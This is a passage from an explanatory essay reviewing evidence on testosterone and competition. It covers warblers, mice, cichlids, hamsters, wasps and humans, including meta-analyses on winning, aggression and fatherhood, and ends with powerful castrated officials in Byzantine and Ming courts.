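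A recent field study tested the hypothesis outside the breeding season. Western subalpine warblers cross the Sahara each spring, and males defend temporary territories during long stops at an oasis in Morocco. In *Testosterone dynamics of migratory birds during stopover*, Aispuro, Maggini and colleagues (2025) played ten minutes of song to seven territory owners, caught them a few minutes later and compared their testosterone with that of 71 undisturbed males. They report in their summary that intrusions raised testosterone up to the physiological maximum, but the detailed results are weaker. The challenged males had levels similar to those of seven males injected with GnRH. Their levels were also higher on average than those of undisturbed males, but this difference was not statistically significant.

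Seven birds are too few to decide the question. The comparison could also have hidden a rise in testosterone, because the researchers challenged all seven males in 2022, but 53 of the 71 undisturbed males came from 2019, when testosterone was generally higher. The pooled comparison group therefore probably had more testosterone than undisturbed males in 2022. Aispuro and colleagues call the matter unresolved.

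Undisturbed males had less testosterone on days when more males held territories nearby, which fits the 1990 paper but contradicted the researchers' own prediction. They suggest that neighbours at a full site have settled their boundaries and tolerate each other, while a half-empty site leaves more ground to dispute. They also suggest that repeated failure to win a territory may lower testosterone in some of the males at a crowded site.

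### Which claims survive

Three of the four scientists who wrote the 1990 paper returned to the hypothesis nearly thirty years later in *Whither the challenge hypothesis?* (Wingfield, Ramenofsky and colleagues, 2019). The paper concedes that the hypothesis in its original form is simplistic, but defends it as fruitful. Researchers have tested it in every major group of vertebrates, including humans, and in insects, and those tests produced concepts that now guide the study of hormones in wild animals. This seems a fair account of the history, since the split between seasonal and male-to-male responses came from people trying to apply the theory, including Wingfield. But a theory can be fruitful and still be wrong about what rivals do to testosterone, so each of its claims has to be judged on its own evidence.

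The claim that has held up best is that a species' mating system predicts how testosterone changes over its breeding season. It held after correction for shared ancestry in 84 bird species, although the part about fathers' care did not. Black coucals, African birds in the cuckoo family, offer some further support because their females compete for mates and their males raise the young. *Androgen-armoured amazons* (2023) compares them with white-browed coucals, a related species with more conventional sex roles. Female black coucals had more testosterone than female white-browed coucals, both before and after an injection of GnRH, while the males of the two species did not differ in the way the role reversal might suggest. However, the injection raised testosterone by a similar amount in females of both species, so female black coucals had a higher level but no greater capacity to increase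 it.

Even this claim has to be interpreted differently now than in 1990. The original paper attributed the seasonal peak in testosterone largely to rivals. If females, nest sites or food cause much of that peak, a species' mating system could predict its hormone profile well but be a poor guide to how males react to a challenge.

A challenge raises testosterone in song sparrows, cichlids and geladas but not in redstarts or blue tits, so the hypothesis does not hold as a general rule. Nobody has found a trait that reliably predicts which species will respond. Brood number seemed to predict the response in comparisons across species, but it failed to do so within a single species. Differences in method may explain some of the negative results, but they can hardly explain those in redstarts, whose testosterone did not rise in response to decoys, real intruders, repeated intrusions or the loss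 of their neighbours.

The effect of extra testosterone on male aggression also depends on the species. It makes male song sparrows and California mice more aggressive. In blue tits, it increases neither song nor aggression towards other males, though it may make males spend more time interacting with females. In great tits, it increases singing but not aggression. Apfelbeck gave breeding redstarts a drug that blocks the androgen receptor and another that stops the body converting testosterone into oestradiol. The treated males still defended their territories, but song made up a smaller part of their defence.

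## How testosterone acts on the brain, and how animals compete without it

Testosterone affects aggression differently across species because the cells that respond to it differ. Its effect on a brain cell depends on the cell's receptors and enzymes, which vary with species, brain region, age and season.

### From the testes to the brain

The chain of signals from the hypothalamus to the testes is slow. According to Geniole and Carré, in *Human social neuroendocrinology*, the last step alone, from the release of luteinising hormone to the release of testosterone, takes an estimated 40 to 70 minutes in people. Yet they describe athletes whose blood testosterone rose significantly during 60 seconds of hard jumping. They suggest that the fight-or-flight hormones adrenaline and noradrenaline cause such quick rises by acting directly on the testes' Leydig cells, which have receptors for them.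 Propranolol, a drug that blocks some of these receptors, prevents the rise in testosterone that exercise normally produces. A similar direct effect might explain how a song sparrow's testosterone can rise within ten minutes of an intrusion, though the drug evidence comes from people and other primates.

Testosterone enters the brain easily because, like other steroids, it dissolves in fat and can pass through the walls of blood vessels and the membranes of brain cells. Its effect depends partly on the cell's enzymes, as Munley and Alward explain in *Control of social status by sex steroids* (2023). Testosterone may bind to the androgen receptor unchanged, or an enzyme called 5α-reductase may first convert it into dihydrotestosterone (DHT), a more potent androgen that acts on the same receptor. Another enzyme, aromatase, may convert it into oestradiol, an oestrogen that acts on oestrogen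 receptors, so an oestrogen causes some of the behaviour that people attribute to testosterone.

Researchers have separated the two routes in Burton's mouthbrooder, an African cichlid fish whose males form a hierarchy. When they gave males fadrozole, a drug that blocks aromatase, the fish attacked other males less often but courted females as much as before. Injections of DHT, which aromatase cannot convert into oestradiol, made dominant males court more without changing their aggression. In this species, fighting seems to depend more on the oestrogen route and courtship on the androgen route, although the gene-editing experiments described below complicate this conclusion.

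How quickly testosterone takes effect depends on where in the cell it acts. Inside the cell, androgen receptors alter gene activity by joining in pairs and attaching to DNA. The cell then has to make new proteins, so the effects usually take hours or days to appear. Steroids can also act at the cell membrane, where they alter ion channels or start a chain of chemical signals within minutes. Munley and Alward describe an experiment by Remage-Healey and Bass on the plainfin midshipman, a fish whose males call both to court females and to threaten rivals. Recordings of the nerve signals that drive the calling muscles showed that androgens, oestrogens and stress hormones each changed the duration of the calls within 15 minutes. According to Oliveira and Oliveira, testosterone increased the uptake of a form of sugar by cultured muscle cells within one minute.

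### Attack, threat and reward

Researchers have linked aggression to the hypothalamus for almost a century. *Sexual Dimorphism in Aggression* describes experiments in which electrically stimulating the hypothalamic attack area made rats attack males, females and even mice. These indiscriminate attacks suggest that other regions normally select the target. Testosterone probably changes how readily such a circuit responds rather than triggering the attack itself, since an electric current can set one off.

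One of those other regions is the amygdala, which processes emotional stimuli and contains many androgen receptors. Mbiydzenyuy and Qulu report that in animals testosterone makes the amygdala respond more strongly to threats and other social cues. Another region is the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis, a small structure strongly connected to the amygdala. In California mice it controls social vigilance, which means watching an unfamiliar animal from a distance. It has both androgen and oestrogen receptors, but male and female mice whose gonads were removed in adulthood still behaved differently from each other after losing a fight.

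A third region, the nucleus accumbens, is involved in an animal's motivation to fight. In *The challenge hypothesis revisited*, Marler and Trainor describe mice that had learned to press a lever for the chance to attack another mouse. The mice pressed less when researchers blocked the region's receptors for dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in reward. Blocking these receptors had a weaker effect on biting and chasing once a fight was under way. Wanting to attack and carrying out the attack therefore depend on partly separate circuits.

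Testosterone seems to be rewarding in its own right. Rats and Syrian hamsters will dose themselves with it, and rats come to prefer a place where they have received it, even when it is delivered only to the nucleus accumbens. How it acts there is unclear. Marler and Trainor cite a genetic study that found androgen receptors in both main types of dopamine-sensitive cell in the region, but *Analysis of androgen receptor expression and activity in the mouse brain* reports only weak and occasional staining. The hormone may need very few receptors to have this effect, or it may work partly by acting at the cell membrane.

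### The winner effect

In many species, an animal that has won a fight is more likely to win its next one, which biologists call the winner effect. It is hard to show that the first win causes the second, because a strong animal tends to win both fights anyway. Oyegbile and Marler (2005), in *Winning fights elevates testosterone levels in California mice and enhances future ability*, solved this problem by deciding in advance which mice would win.

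The researchers randomly assigned 40 male California mice to win zero, one, two or three fights, ten to each group. Each male lived with a female in a cage that served as his territory. For a training fight, the researchers removed the female and put in an intruder that was almost certain to lose. These intruders were on average 8 grams lighter than the residents, which weighed about 42 grams. They were also sexually inexperienced and mildly sedated, and had already lost one or two fights. Two days after training ended, each resident faced a much harder opponent, an alert male that was nearly 6 grams heavier and had won a fight the day before.

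Previous wins raised the chance of winning this last fight, but only the males with three wins did significantly better than those with none. Groups of ten are too small to rule out an effect of one or two wins. Even a single win made a resident attack more quickly, and the more wins he had, the sooner his opponent froze. Experienced winners also made fewer attacks in total, so they were not simply fighting harder.

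The researchers took blood 45 minutes after the last fight, when testosterone normally peaks in this species. Among residents that won that fight, those with three previous wins had more testosterone than those with one or none, but levels of the stress hormone corticosterone did not differ. Testosterone and the winner effect had increased together, which made it plausible that one caused the other but did not prove it.

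Fuxjager, Oyegbile and Marler (2011), in *Independent and Additive Contributions of Postvictory Testosterone and Social Experience*, separated the effect of winning from the effect of the hormone. They castrated 65 males and gave each an implant that kept his testosterone at a normal, steady level, so that winning could no longer raise it. On three consecutive days, 32 of the males beat a smaller intruder. For each of the other 33, the researchers only opened the cage and handled the male. Half an hour later, each male received an injection of either saline or testosterone. The testosterone injection produced a short pulse within the normal range of the natural one and at about the same time. This gave four groups of 14 to 18 males. The next day, every male fought a larger opponent that had recently won.

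Males that had both won and received testosterone were the most likely to win a later fight, and males that had neither were the least likely. The other two groups came in between, and each differed significantly from both extremes. Either a victory or a testosterone pulse alone therefore improved a male's chances, but the full effect required both. The comparison males were handled instead of fighting, so some of the apparent benefit of winning may have come from practice at fighting. The researchers chose handling because a defeat or a peaceful meeting would have had effects of its own.

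The testosterone pulse and the victory also changed behaviour somewhat differently. Males given testosterone attacked sooner and more often than males that had neither the pulse nor a victory. Males that had won without a pulse did not clearly attack more often, but each of their attacks drew more retreats and freezing from the opponent. This may explain why an earlier experiment in the same species, which measured aggression rather than victories, found no effect of winning without a pulse.

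The location of the fight also matters. According to Marler and Trainor, a California mouse that wins in an unfamiliar cage has no testosterone pulse and does not develop the full winner effect. The white-footed mouse, a promiscuous and less territorial relative, normally has neither the pulse nor the winner effect. But when researchers injected white-footed mice with testosterone after their victories, the mice developed a strong winner effect, so the species evidently has circuits that can respond to a pulse.

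In California mice the pulse works through androgen receptors, since drugs that block aromatase do not stop it from promoting aggression. Drugs that block dopamine receptors prevent the winner effect when given after each victory, probably because testosterone makes the victory, or the place where it happened, more rewarding. The number of androgen receptors in the nucleus accumbens also rises after victories at home, which could make the region more sensitive to the next pulse.

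A field experiment supports the idea that animals learn to prefer places where they have had a testosterone pulse. In *Testosterone pulses paired with a location induce a place preference*, researchers gave wild male California mice three injections of testosterone or a placebo at their nests. The testosterone group spent more time at the nest, and the difference lasted for days after their hormone levels had returned to normal. The injections had this effect without a fight, and *Are testosterone pulses a physiological mechanism for expanding activity beyond territories?* notes that the same pulses follow encounters with females, so a pulse does not signal victory alone.

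The effect of a testosterone pulse also depends on whether the male has a mate. In a laboratory test that Marler and Trainor describe, males could approach either an unfamiliar male or an unfamiliar female. Unpaired males normally tended to approach the female, but after a dose of testosterone they tended to approach the male. The same dose had no effect on paired males.

Evidence from other species is mixed. *Winning agonistic encounters increases testosterone and androgen receptor expression in Syrian hamsters* reports that testosterone had risen in winners, but not in losers, 15 minutes after a fight. In one cichlid species, males that had won a first fight won about 90% of their second fights. Oliveira and Oliveira report that this figure fell to chance when winners received a drug that blocks androgen receptors between the two fights. But in the mangrove rivulus, a small fish in which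 most individuals are hermaphrodites, *Sexual phenotype drives variation in endocrine responses to social challenge* reports that winning and losing change how hermaphrodites behave in later contests without changing their androgen or oestrogen levels.

### The same dose before and after adolescence

Male Syrian hamsters attack opponents less often as they pass through adolescence, even though their testosterone rises from undetectable to adult levels over the same three weeks. If the hormone simply promoted fighting, attacks should become more frequent. In *Testosterone differentially modulates the display of agonistic behavior and dominance over opponents*, Castaneda, Whitten and colleagues (2025) tested whether the brain's response to testosterone changes during this period.

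The researchers castrated 23 juvenile male hamsters at 14 days of age and 23 adults at 52 to 62 days. In the same operation they implanted a beeswax pellet that was either blank or contained 5 milligrams of a testosterone compound. Two weeks later, the juveniles were still too young for puberty to have begun. The treated juveniles had on average 4.0 nanograms of testosterone per millilitre of blood plasma and the treated adults 3.5, both normal for an adult male. Each hamster then spent ten minutes in an unfamiliar arena with an opponent of the same age and weight. The researchers had castrated all the opponents and given them testosterone so that hormonal differences among them would not distort the comparison.

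Testosterone made the juveniles attack more and show fewer submissive postures, but it had no significant effect on either behaviour in the adults. In flank marking, a hamster rubs a scent gland on its side against a surface, and adult males use this scent to advertise their rank. Testosterone increased flank marking in adults, both when they met an opponent and when they only smelled other males' bedding. It had no effect on marking in juveniles, although their scent glands grew in response to the hormone.

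The evidence on dominance itself is weaker. Castaneda and colleagues subtracted each male's submissive displays from his aggressive ones, then subtracted his opponent's score from the result. Testosterone raised this index by 16.3 points in juveniles (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 27.3) and by 5.4 in adults (−5.7 to 16.4). Only the juvenile result is significant, but the intervals overlap a great deal, and a direct test found no significant difference in the hormone's effect between the ages (p = 0.16). With 9 to 12 animals per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect in adults. The adults had also come from a commercial breeder, while the juveniles grew up in the laboratory.

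The result for flank marking is more secure because it fits earlier experiments. Castaneda and colleagues cite studies in which males castrated before puberty were given testosterone as adults but still did not flank mark. The brain therefore has to be exposed to hormones from the testes during puberty before testosterone can activate this behaviour in adulthood. Phoenix and his colleagues found the same kind of organising effect in guinea pigs exposed before birth.

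### Taking dominance apart in cichlids

A dominant male Burton's mouthbrooder is brightly coloured, has large testes, holds a territory, courts females and attacks rivals. A subordinate male has none of these traits until he gets a chance to rise in rank. Because the traits change together, they might seem to be parts of a single state that androgens switch on.

Gene editing shows that they are separable. Most vertebrates have one androgen receptor, but most teleosts, the group that includes most living fish, have two, ARα and ARβ, because their ancestor acquired a second copy of its whole genome about 350 million years ago. Alward's laboratory used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to produce mouthbrooders that lacked one or both receptors, and Munley and Alward summarise the results.

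Males without ARα had large testes and bright colours but courted less and performed fewer territorial displays. Males without ARβ courted and defended territories normally but had very small testes and drab colours. Both kinds still physically attacked other males at the normal rate, and only males that lacked both receptors did not attack. Either receptor is therefore enough for attack, but normal display requires ARα and the dominant male's appearance requires ARβ.

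A male cichlid without ARβ behaves like a dominant but looks like a subordinate. Howard, Ramsaroop and colleagues (2023) reported in *Female cichlids attack and avoid—but will still mate with—androgen receptor mutant males* that females were aggressive towards these drab males but still mated with them. Androgens therefore affect a male's social life partly outside his brain, through signals that change how others treat him.

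The knockouts also suggest a link between the androgen and oestrogen routes. Lopez and Alward (2024), in *Androgen receptor alpha deficiency impacts aromatase expression in the female cichlid brain*, report that the gene for brain aromatase, the enzyme that turns testosterone into oestradiol, is less active in males without ARα. They found this reduction in the ventromedial hypothalamus, a region that controls aggression. Androgens acting on ARα may therefore help to maintain aromatase. If so, removing the receptor could reduce aggressive displays partly by lowering oestradiol in the brain.

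In one experiment, researchers injected subordinate males with cyproterone acetate, which blocks both androgen receptors, and then removed the larger male that was suppressing them. The injected males still became colourful and aggressive the next morning, and only courtship failed to appear. Yet males born without either receptor never attack. The drug may have blocked the receptors incompletely. Or the receptors may be needed mainly during brain development, which a lifelong knockout would disrupt but a day of the drug in adulthood would not. The knockouts do not show which explanation is right, so they do not prove that an adult male needs androgens at the moment he fights.

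The roles of androgen receptors can differ among fish, even between species that have the same pair of receptors. Zebrafish males without functional androgen receptors attack and court less than normal males, but they still attack. In medaka, a small Japanese fish, males need ARβ for sexual motivation and ARα for the behaviour that makes females receptive.

### Sparrows in winter

Male song sparrows in western Washington State defend territories all year except briefly while they moult. In *Seasonal Differences of Gene Expression Profiles in Song Sparrow (Melospiza melodia) Hypothalamus*, Mukai, Replogle and colleagues (2009) simulated territorial intrusions to compare the seasons, with eight males in each group. The decoy for control birds was a white-crowned sparrow.

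Faced with a rival, the males sang an average of 25 songs and spent 6.6 minutes within five metres of the decoy, both in spring and in the non-breeding season. They made fewer flights in the non-breeding season, 27 compared with 46 in spring, but still defended their territories vigorously despite having almost no testosterone in their blood.

Sex steroids still seem to play a part in the sparrows' fighting. The brain can make these steroids from cholesterol or from precursors circulating in the blood. *Life-history and hormonal control of aggression in black redstarts* notes that blocking aromatase reduces the whole range of a song sparrow's territorial behaviour, though the effect is less obvious in the breeding season. The male's winter aggression therefore depends on oestradiol, probably made in his own brain. Brain cells may also become more sensitive to sex steroids in winter. Mukai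 and colleagues cite work on spotted antbirds, tropical birds that are also aggressive all year, in which the genes for androgen and oestrogen receptors were more active outside the breeding season.

A blood test measures what the testes release into the circulation, so it would miss hormone made in the brain, which could be plentiful even when the blood contains almost none. Local production also has an advantage for a small bird in winter, since it could sustain aggression without exposing the rest of the body to the harmful effects of high testosterone, such as the failure to moult in juncos that carried implants through the winter.

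Mukai and colleagues also looked for changes in gene activity in the hypothalamus. An intrusion altered the readings for 173 gene fragments in the non-breeding season and 67 in spring, with only one fragment on both lists. The same behaviour may involve different molecular responses in each season, but many of these differences may also be false positives. The team tested about 17,000 fragments, and a threshold of p < 0.01 would produce about 170 positives by chance, though the team confirmed several of the differences with a second method.

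If the brain can make its own steroids, it is puzzling that it ever relies on the testes. After the brain detects a rival, it has to signal the testes to release testosterone, which then has to travel back in the blood. This seems slow and wasteful. Oliveira and Oliveira propose that this route is useful because a hormone in the blood also reaches the muscles and other organs, and so prepares the whole body for the same task. They also cite work on male mice in which aggression varied more among castrated animals than among intact ones, and testosterone treatment removed the extra variation. Hormones from the testes may therefore make behaviour more consistent without being its source. Both ideas are plausible, but neither has had a decisive test.

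The song sparrow's arrangement is not universal. Black redstarts still defended their territories when given the drugs, which included an aromatase inhibitor and so should have blocked steroids from the brain as well as the testes. Neither source appears to be necessary for territorial defense in that species.

### Females and wasps

Most of the animals described so far are males, which reflects what researchers have chosen to study as much as the biology. *Beyond a biased binary* (Smiley, Lipshutz and colleagues, 2022) cites a review of studies of bird physiology, ecology and reproduction from 2003 to 2011. Of those studies, 84% included males and only 58% included females. Yet females of many species compete for nest sites, territories or mates, and their tissues can respond to testosterone in much the same way as those of males.

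Smiley and colleagues conclude that testosterone and aggression are connected in at least some female birds. In several songbirds both are high early in the breeding season, and in some species the more aggressive females have more testosterone. But in most species studied, a challenge from a rival does not raise a female's testosterone.

Female tree swallows are a good test because they need holes to nest in, cannot make their own and fight over the few available. In *Testing hormonal responses to real and simulated social challenges*, George, Wolf and colleagues (2022) confronted some females with decoys. In a second experiment, they removed some of the nest holes, so that displaced females had to compete with those that still had one. They did this before egg-laying, when females can raise their testosterone quickly.

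The females fought hard in both experiments, but their testosterone did not rise, and in some cases it was lower than in unchallenged females. After the decoy test, the most aggressive females had the least testosterone. Yet earlier work had shown that testosterone promotes aggression in this species. Both findings can be true if a female needs some testosterone to be aggressive but does not need a surge each time she fights. They are harder to reconcile with the idea that a contest raises testosterone to prepare the animal for the next one, as it appears to do in California mice.

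Paper wasps compete for rank without testosterone. In a colony of European paper wasps, females form a hierarchy, and the dominant female, the queen, lays most of the eggs. Geniole and Carré describe a 2010 experiment in which Tibbetts and Huang removed either the queen or a worker. Losing the queen set off a contest for the top position, which stayed occupied when a colony lost only a worker. The wasps that had lost their queen then had higher levels of juvenile hormone, and the increase was greatest in those that became most dominant and aggressive.

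Juvenile hormone is named for its role in young insects, which it keeps from maturing too early. It comes from a pair of small glands near the brain. Unlike testosterone, it is not a steroid and does not act through the androgen receptor, but in adult wasps it promotes reproduction, as testosterone does in male vertebrates. The rise in the hormone matches the central prediction of the challenge hypothesis, though the experiment does not establish that the hormone made any wasp dominant.

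Insects and vertebrates probably evolved these responses independently. A hormone that adjusts competition to circumstances therefore seems useful to many kinds of animal. That hormone can be testosterone, oestradiol or something unrelated to either, and it can come from the testes, the brain or an insect's glands. Some animals, such as the redstart defending its territory, seem to compete without needing a sex steroid at the time.

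## Testosterone, rank and ambition in people

Two theories guide most research on testosterone and competition in people. Psychologists borrowed the first, the challenge hypothesis, from the study of birds. The sociologist Allan Mazur proposed the second, the biosocial model of status, in 1976. He drew on studies of male rhesus monkeys, in which testosterone rose sharply in animals that won fights and fell in those that lost.

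### The biosocial model

In Mazur's model, testosterone makes a man more inclined to compete for status, and the outcome of the contest then changes his testosterone. A win raises it and makes him readier for the next contest, while a defeat lowers it and makes him more likely to give way. Mazur and Booth illustrate this in *Testosterone and dominance in men* with two strangers whose eyes meet across a room. If one holds the stare, the other grows uncomfortable and can either look away, which relieves the discomfort but concedes the higher rank, or stare back. Mazur and Booth assume that the winner's testosterone rises over the next few hours and that he stands straighter and may look for another contest. This feedback could explain why victories and defeats often come in runs, much as the winner effect does in California mice.

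The contest need not be physical. Mazur and Booth cite a study of the 1994 World Cup final, in which testosterone rose in Brazilian fans who watched their team win on television and fell in Italian fans. They also cite the 52 Americans held captive in Iran for 15 months, whose testosterone was very high in the first days after their release. This is weaker evidence than the World Cup study, because freedom presumably changed the hostages' food, sleep and stress as well as their status.

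Mazur's biosocial model and the challenge hypothesis differ in what they predict for losers. *Testosterone response to competition in males is unrelated to opponent familiarity* (Oliveira, Uceda and colleagues, 2014) explains that the biosocial model predicts that testosterone will rise in winners and fall in losers. The challenge hypothesis predicts a rise in response to the contest itself, without specifying whether the result matters. It also concerns competition for mates and the care of young, while Mazur's model covers any gain in status, including a win at chess.

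Archer (2006), in *Testosterone and human aggression*, assessed how well the challenge hypothesis fits people and contrasted it with what he called the mouse model, in which more testosterone simply produces more aggression. Puberty is a good test of the two, because a boy's testosterone rises at least tenfold. The mouse model predicts that aggression will rise too, while Archer's version of the challenge hypothesis predicts no general increase. Mazur and Booth describe a three-year study that followed boys to the age of 15 or 16 and found no correlation between their testosterone and their behaviour, or between changes in the two. They concluded that puberty affects boys' behaviour mainly by giving them adult bodies, which lead other people to treat them differently.

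Archer judged that current research supported most of the predictions, although few studies had set out to test the hypothesis. He also noted that it was hard to find evidence for the central prediction, that a surge of testosterone makes men more aggressive in a contest. Thirteen years later, Gray, Straftis and colleagues (2019), in *Human Reproductive Behavior, Life History, and the Challenge Hypothesis*, drew on 400 publications that had applied the hypothesis to people. They found good support for the idea that testosterone is lower in committed partners and caring fathers. The response to competition was more variable and depended on the setting and on personality. In boys, competition seems to raise two other androgens, DHEA and androstenedione, more than testosterone.

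### Winners and losers

Archer combined 12 results on competition and found that testosterone rose more in winners than in losers, by 0.31 standard deviations. The difference was 0.38 in laboratory contests but only 0.05 in sport. A decade later, *Effects of competition outcome on testosterone concentrations in humans* (Geniole, Bird and colleagues, 2016) combined 60 results from more than 2,500 people and found an overall difference of 0.20 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.31). This time the difference was smaller in the laboratory (0.08) than outside it (0.43), evidently because Archer's dozen small studies had been too few to show where the effect was strongest.

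These figures correspond to a rise of about 8% in winners and a fall of less than 1% in losers, which the researchers could not distinguish from no change. The rise in winners fits the biosocial model, but the lack of a detectable fall in losers does not. The results also do not fit a simple version of the challenge hypothesis, in which a contest raises testosterone in winners and losers alike. Both theories could be partly right if the contest raises a loser's testosterone and the defeat then lowers it.

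It is less certain that winning causes the rise in winners' testosterone. In a tennis match, the eventual winner may be fitter, more excited or more active than his opponent, and any of these could affect his hormones. Researchers can rule this out by rigging the contest and choosing the winner at random. When Geniole and colleagues compared the two kinds of study, the difference between winners and losers was 0.35 in genuine contests and 0.03 in rigged ones (−0.08 to 0.14). Winning by itself may therefore have very little effect on testosterone. But rigged contests usually take place in laboratories, where people may not care much about beating a stranger at a button-pressing task, and Geniole and colleagues could not separate these explanations with their data.

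The published studies contained more statistically significant results than their small samples should have produced, which may mean that some null results were not published. In women, the estimated difference was 0.14, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.38, so it is unclear whether winning affects their testosterone.

Oliveira and colleagues' own experiment shows how hard a single small study can be to interpret. They paired 38 male students for a race to connect numbers on a sheet of paper, and secretly gave one man in each pair longer puzzles. Testosterone rose by about a quarter in the losers and did not change significantly in the winners, nearly the opposite of Mazur's prediction. The researchers suggest that losers may have been preparing to win back their status. Another possible explanation is that the losers' testosterone was partly returning to normal, since they had started with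 less than the winners and both groups finished at about the same level.

### Aggression, dominance and leadership

The early correlations between testosterone and aggression have shrunk a little as evidence has accumulated. In *Is testosterone linked to human aggression?*, Geniole, Bird and colleagues (2020) combined more than a hundred results on baseline testosterone, a person's resting level, and separately combined 31 results on short-term changes, usually during a contest.

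| Measure of testosterone | All participants | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline level | r = 0.054 | r = 0.071 | r = 0.002 |
| Short-term change | r = 0.108 | r = 0.162 | r = 0.010 |

An earlier estimate of the correlation between women's baseline testosterone and aggression was 0.13, based on 534 women, but it fell to almost zero with data on 2,334. In men, the correlation between changes in testosterone and aggression is 0.162, which means that these changes account for less than 3% of the variation in aggression. The challenge hypothesis implies that changes should matter more than baseline levels. The correlation in men was stronger for changes, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). The studies of changes in men had an average of 47 participants. Even if the true correlation were 0.246, the top of its confidence interval, a study would need about 100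 men to have a good chance of detecting it. Some researchers think the correlations are weak because cortisol hides part of the relation, an idea that led to the dual-hormone hypothesis.

What most people mean by ambition is closer to dominance than to aggression. Mazur and Booth describe a 1974 study of 36 prisoners, some of whom were chronically aggressive and others socially dominant without being violent. Both groups had more testosterone than prisoners who were neither, and they did not differ significantly from each other. This fits Mazur's view that the hormone goes with dominance and that aggression is one way of achieving it, though with such small groups the study could easily have missed a difference. The evidence linking testosterone to leadership is weaker still. Grebe (2019) cites a 2016 meta-analysis suggesting that the two are unrelated.

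A study of a Japanese university rugby team suggests that the link between testosterone and dominance may depend on the rank a man already has. The team's hierarchy followed the players' year of study, so testosterone could not have determined anyone's rank. In *Testosterone promotes dominance behaviors in the Ultimatum Game after players' status increases*, Inoue, Burriss and colleagues (2023) had players divide 1,000 yen with teammates. One player proposed a split, and if the other rejected it, neither received anything. The researchers counted a player as dominant if he demanded more from others than he offered them.

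In the first round of the study, players with more testosterone were more dominant only if they were in their final year. Among junior players, those with more testosterone were more willing to yield. The researchers tested the team again two years later, when 30 of the original players had become seniors or nearly so, and found that men with high testosterone had grown more dominant as they gained rank. If testosterone produced a general urge to dominate, the juniors with high levels should have been the most dominant. They may instead have wanted status as much as anyone but seen that defying seniors was a poor way to get it. The study does not establish which explanation is right, because it had so few players and their age and experience rose along with their rank.

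### Partners and fathers

The closest human parallel to the birds' trade-off between competing and caring comes from men with partners and children. *Pair-bonding, fatherhood, and the role of testosterone* (Grebe, Sarafin and colleagues, 2019) combined 114 results from 66 studies, some of them unpublished. Single men had more testosterone than men in relationships (r = 0.149), and childless men had more than fathers (r = 0.189).

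Publication bias has probably inflated both figures. In the unpublished results, the correlations were 0.097 for relationships and 0.077 for fatherhood, compared with 0.177 and 0.233 in the published ones. After trying several statistical corrections, Grebe and colleagues put the plausible range at 0.08 to 0.15 for relationships and 0.15 to 0.19 for fatherhood. They estimated that the testosterone gap between single and partnered men is about the same as the normal decline between ages 20 and 25, and that the gap between childless men and fathers is about the same as the decline between 20 and 32.

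Fathers tend to be older than childless men, which alone could explain why they have less testosterone. However, studies that adjusted for age found correlations of about the same size as studies that did not. Fathers are also more likely to have a partner, and Mazur argued in 2017 that marriage should lower testosterone but fatherhood should not. In the six results that compared fathers with childless men of the same relationship status, fathers still had less testosterone (r = 0.248). This favours the challenge hypothesis over Mazur's view, though six results are not many.

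The direction of cause is less clear in men than in birds, where researchers raised testosterone with implants and saw fathers neglect their chicks. A man with low testosterone may be more likely to settle down, or settling down may lower his testosterone. Grebe and colleagues note that the few studies that followed the same men over time support the idea that testosterone falls when men become fathers. None of this research measures ambition at work or in politics, which may persist in a man who has stopped looking for new partners.

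### Why a correlation cannot show that testosterone drives ambition

If a researcher finds that a company's directors have more testosterone than its clerks, the correlation could have any of four explanations. The hormone may have made the directors ambitious, or their promotions may have raised their testosterone. Good health could have both helped their careers and kept their testosterone high. The researcher might also have sampled the directors in the morning, when testosterone is usually higher, and the clerks after lunch.

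Each of the rival explanations has some evidence. The studies of winners suggest that success can raise testosterone, at least in contests people care about. Men with more body fat tend to have less testosterone. The hormone peaks in the late teens and early twenties and then declines, as do men's aggression and lawbreaking, so a sample that mixes ages could show a correlation even if neither caused the other. Time of day also matters. *Day-to-day associations between testosterone, sexual desire and courtship efforts in young men* (Catena, Crewther and colleagues, 2024), which used daily saliva samples from 41 students over a month, found that testosterone was lower the longer a man had been awake.

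That study compared each man with himself, which rules out stable differences between men, such as genes and upbringing, as explanations. Catena and colleagues found no sign that men felt more sexual desire on days when they had more testosterone. They did find preliminary evidence that men put more effort into attracting a partner on those days, particularly single men who had met someone they found attractive. This resembles the pattern in birds, where testosterone above the breeding baseline is associated with competition. The direction of cause is still uncertain, because other studies have found that talking to a potential partner raises a man's testosterone within 15 to 45 minutes. Establishing it requires experiments that change testosterone levels.

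Correlations can help test the stronger claim that ambition requires high testosterone. Finding people who have little testosterone but still want power would be enough to refute it.

### The power motive in women

Women are an obvious test of the claim, because they have far less testosterone than men and many of them seek high office. A defender could reply that the desire for power depends on a woman's testosterone level relative to other women's, or on how sensitive her brain is to the hormone. In that case, the women who most want power should tend to have the most testosterone.

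The direct evidence is inconsistent. Mazur and Booth cite a study of 55 women in which those with higher-status jobs had more testosterone. They also cite a study of 32 college women in which those with more testosterone rated their own status higher, but their peers rated it lower.

In 2007 the psychologists Steven Stanton and Oliver Schultheiss examined the wish for power more directly by asking 49 women to write stories about a set of pictures, then scoring the stories for themes of influencing or controlling other people. Psychologists call the motive measured this way the implicit power motive, because the measure does not depend on what people report about themselves. Women with a stronger power motive had more oestradiol.

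The women then competed in pairs at a task the researchers had rigged. Among those with a strong power motive, oestradiol rose in winners and fell in losers, and the winners' levels were still high the next day. Mazur expected the same pattern in men, but with testosterone. The power motive did not predict how the women's testosterone responded. A smaller study by Stanton and Robin Edelstein in 2009 also found a correlation between women's power motive and oestradiol.

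These results count against the idea that testosterone is the only hormone linked to ambition, but they do not rule out a role for it, because the body makes oestradiol from testosterone. Nor do they show that oestradiol makes women ambitious, since the contest results suggest that success can also change oestradiol. The samples were small, and oestradiol is hard to measure in saliva and varies over the menstrual cycle. The stories may also be a poor measure of everyday ambition, because women whose stories showed a strong power motive did not describe themselves as more dominant.

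### Castrated officials

Castrated men provide a harder test, because they have lost the organs that make nearly all of a man's testosterone. Rulers in China, Persia and the Byzantine Empire employed such men, called eunuchs, in their palaces, and some became extremely powerful. Narses, a eunuch at the emperor Justinian's court, led the Byzantine army that defeated the Ostrogoths in Italy in 552, and then governed Italy for more than a decade. Basil Lekapenos, an emperor's illegitimate son whose family castrated him as a child, dominated the Byzantine government for much of the time between the 940s and 985.

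In China, Wei Zhongxian controlled the Ming court during the 1620s. He had his rivals in the civil service imprisoned and killed, and officials built temples in his honour while he was still alive. He kept control until the emperor who favoured him died in 1627.

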